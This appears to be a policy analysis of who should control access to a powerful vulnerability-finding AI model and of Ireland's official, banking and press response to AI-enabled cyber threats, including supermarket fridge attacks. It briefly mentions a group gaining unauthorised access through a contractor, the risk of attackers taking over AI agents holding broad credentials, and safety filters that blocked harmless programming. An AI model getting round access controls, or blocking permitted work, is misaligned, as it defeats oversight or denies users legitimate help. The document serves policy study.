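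The delay mattered because less than three weeks after the Commission's announcement, Anthropic said that a Chinese model anyone could download had reached Mythos's class. ENISA's access is useful because it lets officials check Anthropic's claims for themselves and give better warnings, but it doesn't let a European bank use Mythos to search its own code. The EU office that enforces the rules for such models began that work with 36 people, according to The Next Web, and it was unclear what the EU would do if the tests found a serious problem.

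### Who should decide

Anthropic's best argument for choosing the users itself is that it knew the model, because its staff had used Mythos for weeks before outsiders saw it. The company could also check applicants' security, monitor what users did and withdraw access. In April, no public body had a procedure for any of this, and waiting for one would have used up much of the head start.

But Anthropic could restrict only its own model, and a less careful rival could sell the same ability to anyone two months later. A company may also favour good customers or its home country, and IAPS pointed out that the public did not know who all the participants were, so outsiders could not check for this. In a statement about the June order, Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical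 facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

Governments can regulate every developer in their jurisdiction, and their intelligence services may know which foreign groups are trying to get such models. They also have to consider people who will never be Anthropic's customers. But they need their own technical knowledge to decide well. IAPS recommended that American agencies build the capacity to test models independently, because most evaluations, including those of Mythos, relied mainly on what developers reported.

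The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants that power to come with disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule it. The June order shows what can go wrong without such safeguards, because officials based it on a finding that much weaker models could apparently reproduce. The Center also imagines a president secretly giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to find out.

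Leaving the decision to governments also raises the question of which government should decide. Britain had published more thorough tests of Mythos Preview than any other country, yet its banks were still waiting for access, partly because of a process in Washington.

People who want wide access point out that an organisation without the model remains exposed to anyone who has it. This is a strong reason to give access to a company with a lot of its own code. It is a weaker reason to give it to a small business that runs only standard software, which mainly needs to install other people's patches.

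Wide access also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22 percent. With 200 it is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is over 99 percent. In practice, the Discord group got in through a contractor on the first day, when only about 50 organisations had access. Vetting can therefore keep a model from attackers only while few people use it. If hundreds of thousands of organisations need access, the model must have safeguards that work even when some users are criminals. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, whose filters also blocked some harmless programming.

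In April, only Anthropic could decide who got access, and it probably did better than an improvised government process would have. The case for leaving that decision to companies weakens as more of them build such models, because the least careful company then determines what attackers can get. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress, which have both quarreled with the administration, want a law with published criteria. By mid-October, the United States had an order labeled voluntary and a framework that had not been made public.

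### Preventing attacks and sharing the defence

Some of these measures were meant to prevent attacks and others to make access fairer, and these two aims could conflict. The export order was meant to keep a dangerous model from foreign attackers, but it also took the model away from allied governments and banks. Anthropic expanded access in June, which gave the model to more defenders at some extra risk of a leak.

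The parts of Trump's order that got less attention were better suited to the problem defenders faced. It told CISA to prioritize defending civilian government systems, and the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would keep groups from searching the same software for the same flaws, check what they found and decide which patches should come first. Anthropic's open-source reports had run into these same difficulties. Joining is voluntary, however, and the clearinghouse can't give unpaid maintainers more time.

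The British government introduced its main legislation in this area, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in November 2025, five months before the Mythos announcement. The bill was meant to extend security and reporting duties to more companies, including data centres and IT service providers. Such duties make all kinds of attacks harder, including the many that need no AI, but they do not affect who may use Mythos.

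Trump's order did address unequal access inside the United States. It directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". But these organisations lack more than permission to use a model. Smaller banks reportedly lacked the computing power to run Mythos, and a rural hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can check the model's findings. The order set aside no new money for them. Under it, the White House budget office was to check whether existing grant programmes had money to spare for people developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

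## The debate in Ireland

Ireland had no part in deciding who got Mythos Preview. Apple and Google, two of Project Glasswing's launch partners, run their European businesses from the country, but the Irish government and Irish banks, like most of the world, had to judge the model without early access to it.

### The official response in April

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre published its assessment on 13 April, after reviewing Anthropic's technical material. It wrote that Claude Mythos's capabilities "appear to represent a significant change" in how people find and patch vulnerabilities. It thought defenders had the advantage for now, because large technology companies were using the model to fix widely used products and there was no sign that attackers had anything comparable. It told organisations to expect faster disclosure of flaws over the coming months. It advised them to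 check what equipment and software they owned, improve their patching and find out how much they relied on products that no longer received updates.

That advice has proved sound, since the number of published flaws doubled in 2026. The judgement about attackers was reasonable in April but was out of date in less than six months. By the end of September, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model anyone could download was in the same class as Mythos.

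The statement also described the model as unavailable for independent testing. That was true for Ireland but not for Britain, whose AISI had already tested it, as two British ministers made public two days later. The Irish NCSC called Anthropic's restricted release "a responsible approach", but also wanted AI developers to give trusted governments access and to work with national incident response teams.

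On 14 April Richard Browne, the agency's director, appeared before the AI committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. Sinéad Gibney, an opposition member, told him that Mythos was a risk to the state if hackers used it. Browne replied that Anthropic was not the risk; the issue was that the company "has demonstrated that this is possible". RTÉ's headline, *New AI model not a risk to State*, made this sound reassuring, but his point was arguably more worrying than Gibney's, because Anthropic could not stop others from building such a model.

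Browne also said that attackers already used AI tools heavily and that Ireland was in a race whether it accepted this or not. The Irish Examiner's *Powerful AI should not be released without safeguards* quoted him as saying that the technical frontier was "leaping ahead every week". RTÉ's *Cybersecurity chief to warn of 'vast and unpredictable' impact of AI* previewed his opening statement, in which he called AI a "revolution".

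He had used similar language in 2023, long before Mythos, when he told another committee that AI could prove more important than the internet, according to RTÉ's *AI could be more important development than internet, committee hears*. His concern was therefore not just a reaction to Anthropic's announcement, though he had no more direct knowledge of Mythos than anyone else in Ireland.

The military witnesses were less specific. Jason Kearney of the Department of Defence said generative AI had brought challenges "broader and more complex than anything we have previously encountered". Brigadier General Mark Staunton, who leads the Defence Forces' Joint Cyber Defence Command, said his unit was considering where AI would be appropriate in military capabilities. RTÉ did not report either man giving an example of an AI-driven attack on Ireland.

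An OECD database that uses AI to summarise and sort news stories classed the hearing as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm, rather than an incident. *Irish Cybersecurity Leaders Warn of AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* is a machine-written entry and not an official OECD view, but the label seems right because the witnesses were mostly giving a forecast.

### Banks and the press

On 28 April The Irish Times asked whether Irish banks were ready for the software updates that Mythos was about to cause. It cited a report by Security Scorecard, a company that rates other companies' security on factors such as how often they patch. Of Europe's 100 largest financial institutions, those in Ireland, Italy and Switzerland were the most likely to have a C rating. According to the report, a C-rated company is about five times as likely to suffer a breach as an A-rated one.

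The national comparison is probably unreliable, because a small country has few banks on such a list. If five of the 100 were Irish, for example, a single bank dropping from B to C would raise Ireland's share of C ratings by 20 percentage points. The report also measured ordinary security and did not test what Mythos could do to a bank.

Its findings about suppliers matter more here. Only 7 percent of the institutions had suffered a direct breach, but 96 percent had been exposed to one through a supplier and 97 percent through a supplier's supplier. A bank can patch its own systems quickly and still depend on a payroll company that doesn't. The newspaper concluded that no amount of work would make the banks' systems foolproof.

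The Irish Times also published an analysis in May that presented Mythos as a new level of cyberattack threat. Stephen Treacy of University College Cork made a more qualified argument in a piece for RTÉ on 17 May. He did not expect AI to create "super hackers" overnight, but thought cybercrime might change from a problem of skill into one of scale, with fewer people able to attack more targets. This is close to the labour-cost argument. He added that even modest gains in efficiency could make attacks much more frequent.

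He also warned against the hype, noting that many attacks still succeeded through basic security failures and that some claims about Mythos might prove overstated. But even if they were, he thought the general trend would be hard to dismiss because AI was steadily improving at programming and long tasks.

If Treacy is right, AI's effect will be difficult to recognise, because an increase in familiar attacks looks much like an ordinary crime wave.

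### What the state was already preparing for

Before Mythos was publicly known, the Irish NCSC's *National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) described a rise in hacktivism, or hacking for a political cause. Hacktivism made up about 80 percent of recorded incidents across the EU, mostly low-level attempts to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Attackers aligned with foreign states sometimes hid among the hacktivists, and the agency had seen this in Ireland during the European elections.

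In February 2026, Browne told RTÉ that his agency saw cyber espionage "on a very, very regular basis", particularly against government. Officials could see where it came from, he said, but Ireland had never formally blamed a country for a cyber incident.

Ransomware was an old problem too. In May 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, a criminal gang attacked the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health service, and forced it to shut down its computer systems. There is no public evidence that AI was behind the ransomware attacks in the run-up to Ireland's EU presidency.

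The presidency, which began on 1 July 2026 and lasts six months, gave hostile groups another reason to pick Irish targets. On its first day, the justice minister was asked what extra cyber resilience measures the state had taken for the period (Oireachtas, 2026). Later that month, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Draft cyber defence plan says Ireland is vulnerable to hostile groups* that the draft plan considered the threats to Ireland "disproportionate" because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. The plan warned of an exposure that would exist with or without better AI, and it isn't evidence that AI had increased the number of attacks.

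The government's most detailed work on AI, the Irish NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), examined a different danger, which arises when public bodies use AI themselves. For example, an AI agent may have powerful passwords and access to several databases, so an attacker who takes control of it can steal data or disrupt services. The agency's survey found that few public bodies had any monitoring designed for AI systems, that skilled staff were hard to find and that some employees were using AI tools without approval. Introducing the accompanying guidance, Browne said AI was changing security "for attackers and defenders alike", according to Irish Legal News' *Government publishes cyber security guidance for public sector AI use*.

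Other plans dealt with security in general. The Irish government's *Cyber Security to support our digital journey* promised a new national strategy in 2026, more staff and resources for the Irish NCSC, a stronger military cyber command and grants for smaller organisations. A National Cyber Security Act is to put the EU's NIS2 directive into Irish law. NIS2 requires organisations that provide essential services to assess their risks, protect their systems and report serious incidents.

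### The supermarket fridges

On 2 November, Musgrave, which owns the SuperValu supermarket chain, confirmed that a suspected cyberattack involving one brand of refrigeration equipment had affected 13 of its shops. Musgrave took chilled and frozen products off sale as a precaution, and staff threw away a large amount of fresh food, according to Connaught Telegraph's *SuperValu stores affected by suspected cyberattack* (2026). A month earlier, criminals in France had remotely raised the temperatures of supermarket fridges in an attack that hit hundreds of them, according to The Irish Times' *Supervalu removes frozen and chilled food from shelves at 13 stores* (2026).

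*SuperValu among several supermarkets hit by Europe-wide cyberattack* (Campbell, 2026) reported that supermarkets in Sweden, Belgium and Luxembourg had the same trouble as SuperValu. Two days later, the Irish Examiner's *SuperValu cyberattack* (2026) reported that nine EU countries were affected. Irish police and the Irish NCSC were investigating possible links to ransomware or a hostile state.

People in Ireland were already nervous about AI. In late September, The Irish Times had published *AI agents are hacking government agencies. It’s ‘really scary’ for cybersecurity* (2026). The day after the SuperValu news, *Supermarket disruption will occur again as AI makes hacking easier* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Ronan Murphy, who founded the security company Smarttech, predicted more disruption of this kind. His prediction is not evidence about how these attackers got in.

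No public evidence links the fridge attacks to AI, and Musgrave's statement did not mention AI. Investigators were considering whether the attackers were a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service, and either could have carried out the attacks with or without an AI model.

It is still easy to see why people suspected AI. The French attacks came in October, within weeks of Anthropic's warning about the downloadable Chinese model. The target also fits the labour-cost argument, because the software in a supermarket fridge is fairly obscure.

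But a shared password is a simpler explanation that fits just as well. If the manufacturer had left the same one on every fridge, an attacker would have needed only that password and a list of addresses. AI involvement would be more plausible if the attackers used a previously unknown flaw, though people have found such flaws without AI for decades. Musgrave had also been attacked before, in October 2017, when hackers got into its network and affected its SuperValu, Centra and Daybreak shops, according to Silicon Republic's *Irish supermarket networks including Super Valu fall victim to cyberattack* (2017).

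Some commentators had linked fridges with AI even before the Irish attack. On 23 October, *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) criticised a post by Gary Marcus titled "Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents", which listed recent reports about AI, cyberattacks or both. Lawson discussed the list under the heading "Banks and Refrigerators Taking Hits" and called one of the tactics conflation. Readers of such a list can easily conclude that AI was behind every item. Marcus had accused Anthropic in June of scaremongering, so people who doubt the company's claims can make this mistake too.

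### Whether panic helps the attackers

Irish politicians and newspapers took the fridge attacks as part of a trend. The Irish Times' *‘Almost daily’ cyberattacks are ‘very, very worrying’, warns Taoiseach* (2026) quoted Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (prime minister). An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) described the supermarket attacks as a sign of threats to come. Healy (2026), in *Ireland is facing a cyber winter with little sign of a thaw*, blamed the cost of recent attacks on how thoroughly the country had digitised. His explanation doesn't depend on AI, because internet-connected fridges give any attacker more to target.

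In *Panic over cyberattacks plays straight into the hands of those behind them*, Ryan (2026) disagreed with the general mood, arguing that panic helps the attackers and that the weather is a bigger risk.

In *We are in a security 'grey zone'*, O'Sullivan (2026) describes an incident that supports his first point. Because of a generic email, military jets were scrambled, aircraft were grounded, two broadcasters went off air, and police and ministers had to spend time responding. Sending the email required neither Mythos nor any hacking skill, and most of the disruption must have come from how people responded, since an email can't ground an aircraft by itself.

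Ryan's argument applies best to attackers who want attention or disorder, since public fear gives them what they want. It also applies to some extent to extortionists, because a company under public pressure may pay sooner. It applies much less to spies, who want to go unnoticed, and it doesn't help a supermarket decide whether to worry about its fridges. In April, the Irish NCSC advised listing equipment and finding unsupported products, which a company can do without panicking.

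### Counting attacks in Ireland

"Almost daily" attacks would be a reason to spend more on security, but the phrase doesn't show that attacks have increased, let alone that AI is the cause. Even the fridge attacks are hard to count. If one group used one weakness in one brand of equipment, they could count as one attack, as nine (one for each country) or as hundreds (one for each shop).

A real increase in attacks could also have several causes. Ireland had the EU presidency in the second half of 2026, hacktivism was already growing and more equipment was online. To blame AI, investigators would need direct evidence of the kind that Anthropic and Google found in other cases, and they would have to ask whether the attack would have happened anyway. If a gang gets in with a stolen password and uses a chatbot only to translate its ransom note, AI did not cause the attack. Investigators could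 also miss AI's role, because it can help attackers without leaving any sign.

Ireland's new law will make the number of reported attacks harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that Irish organisations suffer 1,000 serious attacks a year and report 10 percent of them. If the law raises that share to 30 percent while attacks increase by a fifth, reports will rise from 100 to 360.

| | Attacks | Share reported | Reports |
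|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| After the law, with no change in attacks | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| After the law, with a fifth more attacks | 1,200 | 30% | 360 |

Reports rise by 260, but 200 of these would have appeared even if attackers had done nothing new. The other 60 reflect a real increase, and AI might account for all, some or none of it. If the law takes effect just as criminals are learning to use models like Mythos, Irish statistics will show a steep rise that many people will be tempted to blame on AI.
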